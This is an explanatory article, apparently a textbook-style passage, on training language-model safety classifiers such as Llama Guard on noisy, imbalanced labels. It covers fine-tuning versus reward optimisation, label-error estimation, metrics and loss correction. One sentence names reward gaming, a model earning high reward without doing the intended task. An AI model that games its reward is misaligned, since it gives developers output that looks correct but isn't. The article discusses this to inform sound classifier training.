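# Training language models on noisy, imbalanced labels: supervised fine-tuning and offline reward optimisation

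## The task and the two ways to train

A language model can work as a classifier, answering a fixed question about a text with one of a few permitted words. The question might be whether a comment is toxic, whether a claim is true, or whether a prompt is a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety training). A general-purpose model usually needs further training to answer one such question well, using examples that people have labelled with answers. These labels are often partly wrong, imbalanced or few in number. Developers can train on them in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives the labelled answer. Reward optimisation turns each label into a reward, a number that scores an answer, and trains the model to give answers with higher rewards.

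### One word, two probabilities

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes a typical case, a safeguard model that Meta built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It takes written guidelines and a conversation as input. The first line of its output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the categories violated. Each of the two words is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and this makes the model a classifier. Before writing the first token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score.

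Suppose someone asks how to open a locked door without a key, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.68 and "unsafe" 0.28, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens. Counting only the two permitted words, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.28/0.96, or about 0.29. Training affects this probability, but the developer separately chooses the threshold above which messages are blocked. A threshold of 0.5 would let this message through, while 0.2 would block it.

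The notation $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ means the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to input $x$. The model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, is called a policy. "Unsafe" is the positive answer (1) and "safe" is the negative (0).

### How labels go wrong

Labels have three common defects. Label noise means that the recorded label, $\tilde y$, differs from the correct one, $y$. Class imbalance means that one answer is correct far more often than the other. Sparse supervision means few labelled examples, or little information in each.

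Imbalance and sparsity depend on the question as well as the data. Meta's own testers labelled 13,997 prompts for Llama Guard and marked 7,228 of them safe, which is close to an even split. If the question is whether a prompt concerns suicide or self-harm, only 89 are positive, and a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.4% of the time. Inan and colleagues kept a quarter of the data for evaluation, which would leave about 67 of those 89 for training. A yes-or-no label for a whole conversation also carries at most one bit of information and does not show which sentence was the problem.

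Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out three models of label noise. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With two possible labels, each label is flipped with probability $\rho$. Even this mild form does damage when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are truly unsafe and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 95 unsafe messages keep the label "unsafe" and 495 harmless ones acquire it, so 84% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong.

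Class-conditional noise allows a different rate for each true class. Two numbers describe it:

$$\rho_0=P(\tilde y=1\mid y=0),\qquad \rho_1=P(\tilde y=0\mid y=1).$$

Annotators who choose "safe" whenever they are in doubt produce a high $\rho_1$ and a low $\rho_0$. Under this noise model, though, every message in a class has the same chance of a wrong label, whether it is a borderline joke or a plain greeting.

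When noise depends on the input, that assumption no longer holds, and the chance of error becomes $P(\tilde y\mid x,y)$, which can change from one message to the next. This is the realistic case, but *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most algorithms of its day handled only noise that doesn't depend on the input, because input-dependent noise is hard to model.

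Dialect is a clear source of unreliable labels in moderation data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity and used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35). These correlations alone don't prove the labels wrong, since the tweets might differ in content, so Sap and colleagues also had new workers rate a sample of 1,351 tweets, with or without a note of the tweet's likely dialect. Asked whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone, workers answered a plain "yes" in 42.5% of ratings without the note and 33.1% with it, though the texts were the same. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers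 may simply have wished not to seem prejudiced, but a label that changes this much when a line of context is added is a poor record of the text.

The trained models reproduced the pattern. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the first collection, and it labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was nevertheless higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

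More annotators do not necessarily help. Majority voting removes independent mistakes but not errors that most of the voters share. Inan and colleagues note that it reduces label noise in ToxicChat, a moderation benchmark. But the two Twitter collections had at least three and five workers per tweet respectively, and their labels still correlated with dialect. It also matters who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in automated moderation, cites work in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

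An average noise rate hides variation between groups of messages. Suppose that $\rho_0$ is 5% for four-fifths of harmless messages and 30% for the remaining fifth, which are written in one dialect. The overall rate is 10%, and a correction based on it is too strong for most messages and far too weak for those in the dialect. Unlike random flips, errors tied to dialect follow a pattern that a model can learn from the text, so a larger dataset with the same bias reinforces them.

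Experiments by Islam and colleagues suggest that the structure of label errors matters, separately from their rate. They blurred, distorted or otherwise degraded inputs, then had a pool of classifiers label them. This produced 90 benchmark settings in which the cause of the errors was known. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable levels of noise from fallible raters. The data were small images and census-style tables, so the results suggest a risk for text but do not measure it.

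### What each objective asks of the model

Let $D$ be the dataset of inputs with their recorded labels. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big],$$

and reward training maximises the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(a,\tilde y)\big],$$

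where $r$ is usually 1 if the answer matches the recorded label and 0 if it does not.

Minimising the cross-entropy loss trains the model to put as much probability as it can on each example's recorded answer. Maximising the expected reward trains it to give answers that score well on average, with each answer's score weighted by the model's probability of giving it. If the locked-door message is labelled "unsafe", the model's probability of 0.29 for that label gives a loss of 1.24 and an expected reward of 0.29. As that probability increases, the loss falls and the expected reward rises.

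*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation of an expert, which depends heavily on the quality of the expert's answers. It describes reward training as updating the model from its own answers. In moderation, the "expert" may be a crowdworker who has misread a dialect, and the reward comes from the same crowdworker. The correct label $y$ appears in neither formula, so if the message about the door was harmless but labelled "unsafe", both objectives still push the model towards "unsafe". Any protection that rewards offer against noise must therefore come from something other than better information about $y$. It could come from how strongly each objective pushes on different examples, or from a reward that scores something besides the match with the given label.

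### Two settings called offline

Offline reward optimisation means training a model to increase its reward on a fixed dataset, with no new labels or human feedback. It covers two settings that differ in what the dataset contains.

The dataset stores a label for every message, so a program can score any answer by comparing it with that label. The model generates new answers throughout training, and the program grades each one immediately.

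With stored answers, the dataset holds one answer that some earlier system gave to each message, together with the reward that this answer earned. Imagine the log of a moderation tool that let a message through, with a reward based on whether users complained. The log holds no reward for blocking the message, because nobody tried it. (If the reward only marks an answer as right or wrong and there are just two answers, the missing value follows from the recorded one. Complaints, costs and longer answers allow no such inference.)

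Papers use "online" and "offline" in different ways. Much of the literature on language models uses them to describe which version of the model produced the answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, calls sampling online if the answers come from the current model and offline if they come from the model as it was before reward training began. Jiang and colleagues likewise use "reinforcement learning", the general name for methods that raise expected reward, only for the online kind. By that usage, training on stored labels is online reinforcement learning if the current model samples the answers, even though the labels never change. *BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026), which makes the boldest claim for rewards over supervised fine-tuning, calls its method offline because the dataset is static, yet its algorithm samples a fresh answer at every step.

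Training can work considerably better when the answers come from a recent copy of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with reference answers, and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that produced the training answers. Their main algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Before this training, the model solved 47.4% of a standard test set. Training on answers generated once, at the start, raised this to 53.7%. Refreshing the copy every 100 updates raised it to 58.9%, and refreshing it at every update gave about the same result.

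That result may not carry over to a safety classifier. A mathematics problem has many possible worked solutions, and fresh sampling can find better ones. A model that replies with one of two words has only two possible answers, and the stored label is enough to score both, so fresh sampling adds little unless the model writes out its reasoning before it decides. *Veri-R1* (2025) compares online and offline training on claim checking, a task closer to classification, where no earlier work had compared them systematically.

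### PPO, GRPO and RLVR

Most reward training of language models makes an answer more probable if it earned more reward than expected, and less probable if it earned less. The difference between the answer's reward and the expected reward is the advantage, $A$. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, define it as the excess of an action's return over a baseline. Algorithms differ in how they set the baseline and how they limit the size of a single update.

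Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between two steps, drawing answers from the current policy and then making several passes of training over them. The baseline comes from a value function, which the algorithm trains alongside the policy to predict the reward. To limit the update, PPO tracks the ratio $w=\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)$ between the new and the old probability of the answer, and maximises

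$$\mathbb E\big[\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and an old probability of 0.5 for "unsafe", the objective gives no incentive to raise that probability above 0.6 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.4 when the advantage is negative. The next round of sampling resets the old probability to its current value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit. Implementations often add an entropy bonus, a small term that rewards spread-out probabilities, so that the policy keeps sampling both answers.

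A value function for a language model is typically another network of about the same size, which is expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same input, scores them all, and takes the group's average as the baseline. In the standard form it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

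$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If six of eight answers match the recorded label, each match has an advantage of about 0.58 and each mismatch about −1.73. If all eight match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that message in that round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because each answer is judged only against the others for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. GRPO's standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

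Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) specifies where the reward comes from but not which algorithm to use. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaced the usual reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, with a function that checks the answer. A correct answer receives a fixed reward and any other answer receives 0, and PPO trains the model on these rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that the check is often a comparison with an existing label. In those cases, "verifiable" means only that a program can compare the answer with the label, which may be wrong.

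Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for accepting incorrect answers and one for rejecting correct ones. They write these rates as $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, symbols that refer to different events in class-conditional label noise. If a harmless message is labelled "unsafe", the checker rewards the wrong answer and not the right one, so a single bad label causes both errors.

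Does training for reward cope better with bad labels than supervised fine-tuning does, and what are its drawbacks? Sampling and scoring answers takes extra computation, but two other problems are more serious. The model may get a high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward gaming. It may also lose calibration, the agreement between the probability it states and how often it is right. Developers use that probability when they set a threshold for a safeguard such as Llama Guard.

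## Measuring the labels and choosing a score before training

Before training, a developer needs to know how many labels are wrong, where the errors concentrate, and whether the score used to compare models is reliable. Carefully relabelling a small sample provides much of this information. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 messages, of which 500 are truly unsafe, with random errors that flip 5% of the labels in each class.

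| | Recorded "unsafe" | Recorded "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Truly safe | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

Both noise rates are 5%, yet half of the "unsafe" labels are wrong and only 0.3% of the "safe" ones are. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, call the chance that a given label is wrong the inverse noise rate. If $p$ is the share of messages that are truly unsafe, Bayes' rule gives this rate for the "unsafe" labels:

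$$P(y=0\mid\tilde y=1)=\frac{\rho_0(1-p)}{\rho_0(1-p)+(1-\rho_1)p}.$$

### Estimating the noise rates

A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 905 labelled "safe" and 95 labelled "unsafe". The most important errors are among the "unsafe" labels, so the developer draws another 205 messages with that label, for a total of 300. Several people then relabel both groups using written criteria, without seeing the recorded labels.

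Suppose they find 150 errors among the 300 "unsafe" labels and 3 among the 905 "safe" ones. Scaled to the full dataset, that is 475 wrong labels out of 950 and 30 out of 9,050. The estimate of $\rho_0$ is 475/(475 + 9,020), or 5.0%, and the estimate of $\rho_1$ is 30/(475 + 30), or 5.9%. The estimate of $\rho_0$ is much more precise, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 5.5%. The interval for $\rho_1$ runs from roughly 1% to 16%, because the estimate depends on just three unsafe messages found among the "safe" labels. With so few errors, the developer should use an exact binomial interval instead of the usual normal approximation. To narrow the interval, the developer would need to relabel many more "safe" messages. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, also find that the error of such estimates depends on the sampling technique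 as well as on the noise.

When annotators recheck equal numbers of flagged and unflagged labels, it is easy to forget to scale the results to the whole dataset. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a detector that compares each label with those of similar texts. It flagged between 2% and 15% of the labels in eleven toxicity and safety datasets. To test it, they had annotators recheck 2,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. The annotators found 415 wrong labels among 1,000 flagged comments and 189 among 1,000 unflagged ones, so Zhu and colleagues report that the detector caught 68.7% of the 604 errors they found. But the detector had flagged only 4.8% of the dataset. Weighted by group size, the flagged errors amount to 2% of all labels and the unflagged errors to 18%. By that calculation, the detector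 caught about a tenth of the errors, and the annotators would reject about a fifth of all the labels.

Developers can also check estimates of $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ against the recorded class sizes. The share of messages labelled "unsafe" is $(1-p)\rho_0+p(1-\rho_1)$, which must lie between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_1$. For toxicity in Civil Comments, Zhu and colleagues estimate a $\rho_0$ of 29.7% and a $\rho_1$ of 22.7% without relabelling anything. At least 29.7% of the comments would then have to be labelled "toxic", but they report that only 14% are. Their estimator assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, which is doubtful for toxicity because two comments can differ by one word and only one of them be toxic.

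The next step is to look for groups of messages with unusually many label errors. In the largest recent audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers inspected all 400,000 scanned documents in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting documents into 16 types. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Of the mislabelled letters that the team could relabel, 84% were really memos. For moderation data, the groups to compare might be dialects, topics, sources or individual annotators. Small groups need their own samples. If only 60 of the 300 relabelled "unsafe" messages are in a particular dialect, an estimated error rate of 50% for that dialect has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

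An interval accounts for sampling error but not for the relabellers' mistakes. Larson and colleagues had earlier estimated from a sample that 8.1% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong, excluding documents with several valid labels. The full review found an error rate of 9.0% on the same part of the data, a larger difference than sampling error explains. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers can notice some patterns of error only after reading a great many documents of one type.

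### Finding likely errors

If several annotators labelled each message, their votes can help find mistakes with little extra work. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes flagging possible mistakes using the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they split. This makes sense where only one label can be right, but people also disagree because a message is ambiguous. Most comments in Civil Comments have four or six raters, and *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) notes that the raters voted "toxic" unanimously in very few cases. A rule that flagged every split vote would therefore flag nearly all the toxic comments, and it would miss any error that all the raters shared. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collects an explanation with each label, which helps to separate a mistake from a defensible reading.

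Confident learning needs only one label per message. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, rotating the parts until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. For each class $j$, the method sets a threshold equal to the average probability of $j$ among the $N_j$ messages labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x:\,\tilde y=j}\hat p(j\mid x).$$

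If a message has a different label but its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$, the method counts the label as a likely error. If the message reaches the threshold for more than one class, the method picks the most probable of them. Separate thresholds help with rare classes. A model that seldom gives "unsafe" a high probability will have a low threshold for it, so the method may flag a message labelled "safe" even when the model gives "safe" a higher probability.

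In the 10,000-message example, a classifier that had learned the noise rates perfectly would give each message a probability of 0.95 for its true class. The threshold for "unsafe" would be 0.5, because half of the messages with that label are really safe, and the threshold for "safe" would be 0.9475. Confident learning would then find every wrong label. However, a safe message labelled "unsafe" exceeds the "safe" threshold by only 0.0025. If a real model's probabilities scatter evenly around 0.95 by much more than that, the method will miss nearly half of those 475 errors. The proof by Northcutt and colleagues that confident learning can find errors exactly assumes that the probabilities stay on the correct side of the thresholds and that noise depends only on the true class.

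Hard examples can be flagged as label errors even when their labels are correct. If a classifier misreads sarcasm, it will give a sarcastic joke correctly labelled safe a low probability of being safe, just as it would a real threat mislabelled as safe. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and showed the flagged items to five crowdworkers each. They counted a flag as confirmed if fewer than three workers agreed with the recorded label, which is a loose standard. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they confirmed 54 out of 275. For IMDB film reviews, they confirmed 725 out of 1,310, but in 552 of those no answer won a majority. Many of these 552 reviews are probably ambiguous and have no clear correct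 label.

A classifier learns systematic errors, such as those tied to dialect, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Larson and Leach tested confident learning with eleven models against their review of RVL-CDIP's 40,000 test pages. Depending on the model, it found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the labels that reviewers had judged wrong or could not settle. The most accurate model found the fewest. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, while the review found 11.8%.

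Confident learning does much better on other data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that it ranked wrong CIFAR-10 labels above correct ones 97% to 99.8% of the time, with both random and human errors. The difference probably depends on whether a model can learn the errors. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that human errors in text are harder to detect than synthetic ones, and that simply ranking held-out examples by a fine-tuned language model's loss beat more complex detectors. Either ranking is a good way to choose which messages people should check next, but the number of flagged labels is a poor estimate of the noise rate.

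### Scores for rare classes and noisy labels

Let TP and FP be the numbers of messages that a classifier correctly and wrongly calls unsafe, and TN and FN the numbers that it correctly and wrongly calls safe. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are right, recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches, and F1 combines the two:

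$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

These scores depend on the threshold above which the classifier labels a message "unsafe". AUROC and AUPRC summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under a curve of recall against the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe messages.

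The table shows how a classifier that always answers "safe" compares with a perfect one in the running example.

| Score | Always "safe", true labels | Always "safe", recorded labels | Perfect classifier, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | undefined | 95% |
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.57 |

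As with the self-harm prompts earlier, a classifier that labels everything negative can have high accuracy when positives are rare. Its AUROC is only 0.5, but AUROC can still be high for a classifier with poor precision. For example, a yes-or-no filter that catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones has an AUROC of 0.925. If 500 of 10,000 messages are unsafe, it blocks 450 unsafe messages and 475 safe ones, so its precision is only 49%. Developers can see this problem by measuring precision and recall at the threshold they intend to use.

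McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for rare classes, though many practitioners prefer it. They show that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In moderation, it could rise more for an improvement on a forum with a lot of abuse than for an equal improvement on a forum with less.

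Noisy test labels distort all of these scores. On the recorded labels, the perfect classifier appears to miss half of the unsafe messages, because half of the "unsafe" labels are false. Under symmetric noise, accuracy still ranks models correctly on average, since a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of $\rho+(1-2\rho)a$. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that this no longer holds when the two noise rates differ. If annotators marked 300 of the 500 unsafe messages "safe" and made no other mistakes, the perfect classifier would score 97% and the one that always answers "safe" would score 98%.

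AUROC holds up better. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that, under class-conditional noise, optimising it on noisy labels remains consistent with optimising it on clean ones. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of "unsafe" and "safe" labels that are wrong, then on average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{recorded}}-\tfrac12=(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

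The models stay in the same order, but in the running example every gap between them shrinks by about half, so a real improvement is harder to detect.

Noisy labels can lead to a poor choice of threshold even when the score ranks examples well. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives an example in which 15% of the recorded negatives are really positive. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for true negatives and 2 for true positives. A threshold of 2.52 has a false-positive rate of 5% when measured on the noisy labels, but its true rate is only 0.6%, and it misses about 70% of the positives. A threshold set on clean labels at a true rate of 5% would miss about 36%.

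### Why the test set must be clean

The result for AUROC does not hold when label errors depend on the text. For example, a model that has learned the annotators' prejudice against a dialect will agree with the test labels more often than a fair model does, and no score computed from those labels will reveal the fault.

This appears to have happened with RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach found a definite correction for 1,166 of the 40,000 test labels, so a classifier that got all of those pages right could score at most 97.1% on the original labels. The best published score is 98.8%, so that model must be reproducing several hundred of the wrong labels. Overlap between the training and test data may help it do so, because 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Developers should therefore remove duplicates and near-duplicates as well as correct the labels.

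Northcutt and colleagues found a similar tendency in image classifiers, where larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the systematic errors in test labels. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 6%.

The relabelled random sample can be the clean test set if the developer keeps it out of training, including any repair that uses the estimated noise rates. The developer can add the extra "unsafe" messages if they weight each result to restore the original proportions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests the reliability of a toxicity classifier by combining a small sample of true labels with a larger set labelled only by an imperfect judge. A clean set can still be too small. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only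 about 50 truly unsafe ones, so a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, enough to hide a sizeable difference between two training methods.

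## Supervised fine-tuning on wrong labels, and its repairs

Supervised fine-tuning treats every label as correct. A moderate number of scattered errors may do little harm at first, because the correct labels on similar messages outweigh them. The damage grows as training continues and the model fits individual wrong labels.

### How a model comes to fit wrong labels

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to a message's recorded label. The cross-entropy loss for that message is $-\log\pi$. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that its gradient contains the factor $1/\pi$:

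$$\nabla(-\log\pi)=-\frac{1}{\pi}\,\nabla\pi.$$

A message counts more in the update when the model gives its recorded label a lower probability. The model computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient on the recorded label's score has magnitude $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is that label's probability. A recorded label with a probability of 0.02 gets a gradient of magnitude 0.98, which is 49 times that of a recorded label with a probability of 0.98.

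With clean data this is useful, since training concentrates on the messages the model gets wrong. With noisy data, many of those messages have wrong labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 9,500 are truly safe, and 475 of these are labelled "unsafe". Suppose the model has learned what safe messages look like and gives each of them a 0.02 probability of "unsafe". The 475 wrong labels push towards "unsafe" with a total force of 475 × 0.98, or about 466. The 9,025 correct labels push back with 9,025 × 0.02, or about 181. The wrong labels therefore have the larger effect, although the correct ones outnumber them 19 to 1. If the model treats all safe messages alike, its probability of "unsafe" rises until the two forces balance at 0.05, which is the noise rate.

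To lower the loss further, the model has to distinguish the 475 mislabelled messages from the other 9,025. If the errors are random, no general feature separates them, but a large network can memorise each message's particular names and phrasing. Memorising usually takes longer than learning the general pattern, because thousands of messages push the model towards that pattern and only one pushes it towards its own details. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) traces this account to Liu and colleagues, who named the initial stage "early learning" in 2020. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, went through phases of fitting, settling and memorisation when trained on noisy labels.

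The 2026 paper also reports new experiments in which the researchers flipped some of the positive and negative labels on 10,000 Yelp reviews, fine-tuned three language models on those reviews, and measured accuracy on 1,000 reviews with clean labels.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
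| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Typing errors in the reviews, by contrast, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Training on the flipped labels mostly changed the later layers of the networks, which hold most of the information about the task.

When the researchers repeated the Llama 2 run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A single run at that noise level is therefore weak evidence, and Llama 2's apparent improvement at 30% may be due to chance. Accuracy also depends on which labels are flipped. GPT-2's 75.5% comes from flipping examples selected for their influence on the model, while random flips at the same rate gave 82.3%.

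LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, which might leave less room for memorisation. The paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found such methods more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. Its own check on GPT-2 found no such benefit, with 73.9% for LoRA and 75.5% for full fine-tuning.

Each model in the Yelp experiments trained for a fixed time, so the results do not show memorisation setting in. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of training, fine-tuning the 250-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5 on science questions with mostly wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 42.3% with 200 updates to 40.1% with 1,000.

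### What a well-fitted model outputs

Suppose the model has learned the general pattern without memorising individual labels. Its probabilities are still wrong, in a way that a developer can calculate. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that a message is unsafe, given its text. An "unsafe" label can come from an unsafe message that kept its label or from a safe one whose label flipped, so under class-conditional noise the probability of that label is

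$$\tilde\eta=(1-\rho_1)\,\eta+\rho_0\,(1-\eta)=(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta+\rho_0.$$

If the model gives such messages a probability $h$ of "unsafe", its average loss is $-\tilde\eta\log h-(1-\tilde\eta)\log(1-h)$. The loss is lowest at $h=\tilde\eta$, so cross-entropy trains the model to predict the recorded label, including its errors.

With $\rho_0=0.05$ and $\rho_1=0.30$, the formula becomes $\tilde\eta=0.65\eta+0.05$. A message that is certainly safe gets 0.05, one that is certainly unsafe gets 0.70, and one with an even chance of being unsafe gets 0.375. Because the annotators mislabelled unsafe messages more often than safe ones, a filter that blocks at 0.5 lets messages through until $\eta$ reaches 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69.

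Solving for $\eta$ undoes the distortion:

$$\eta=\frac{\tilde\eta-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

Alternatively, the developer can keep the outputs unchanged and move the cutoff. To block at a true probability of $t$, the cutoff on the model's output should be $(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)t+\rho_0$. This is 0.375 for $t=0.5$, and 0.18 for a stricter filter with $t=0.2$. Neither change requires retraining. As long as $\rho_0+\rho_1$ is below 1, the order of the messages stays the same.

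For a true cutoff of 0.5, the corrected cutoff is $(1+\rho_0-\rho_1)/2$, which is not very sensitive to errors in the noise rates. In the earlier example, relabelling a sample put $\rho_0$ at about 5% but narrowed $\rho_1$ only to between 1% and 16%. The corrected cutoff is therefore between 0.445 and 0.52.

Noise that varies between groups is a bigger problem. In the earlier dialect example, $\rho_0$ was 30% for one fifth of harmless messages, 5% for the rest and 10% overall. Suppose $\rho_1$ is 30% throughout. A model that has learned the dialect's noise rate gives a harmless message in that dialect a probability of 0.30. Inverting with the average rate turns this into 0.33, so the correction slightly worsens the error. For the other harmless messages the result is −0.08, which cannot be a probability. A large number of results below 0 or above 1 suggests that the noise rates are wrong,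 that they vary between groups, or that the model has memorised labels.

Symmetric noise does not move the 0.5 cutoff, because $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ cancel. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, note that a sufficiently flexible model should therefore withstand almost any level of such noise, given enough data. The Yelp models were trained on 10,000 reviews, and the labels to flip were not always chosen at random, so their losses do not contradict the theory.

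### Early stopping and loss correction

Early stopping is the simplest protection against memorisation. The developer scores the model on held-out messages at regular intervals and keeps the version with the best score. The method needs no noise rates, but it assumes that the model learns the correct pattern before it learns the wrong labels. Errors tied to a dialect break this assumption, because the model can pick up their pattern early. The model may also learn unusual but correctly labelled threats late, and early stopping would then leave them unlearned. Even a model stopped at the best point gives the distorted probabilities just described, so its cutoff still needs correcting.

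Loss correction builds the noise rates into training. As *L_DMI* (2019) recounts, Natarajan and colleagues found a general way to correct a loss for two classes. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and called it backward correction. They also studied an alternative, forward correction, which is easier to follow. It converts the model's probability of "unsafe" into the probability of an "unsafe" label,

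$$\tilde h=(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,h+\rho_0,$$

and applies cross-entropy to $\tilde h$. The loss is lowest when $\tilde h=\tilde\eta$, so $h$ itself settles at $\eta$. Forward correction also weakens the push from improbable labels. Take a message with the label "safe" to which the model gives a 0.98 probability of "unsafe". With the same noise rates of 5% and 30%, its loss falls from 3.91 to 1.16, and the push on the score falls from 0.98 to about 0.04.

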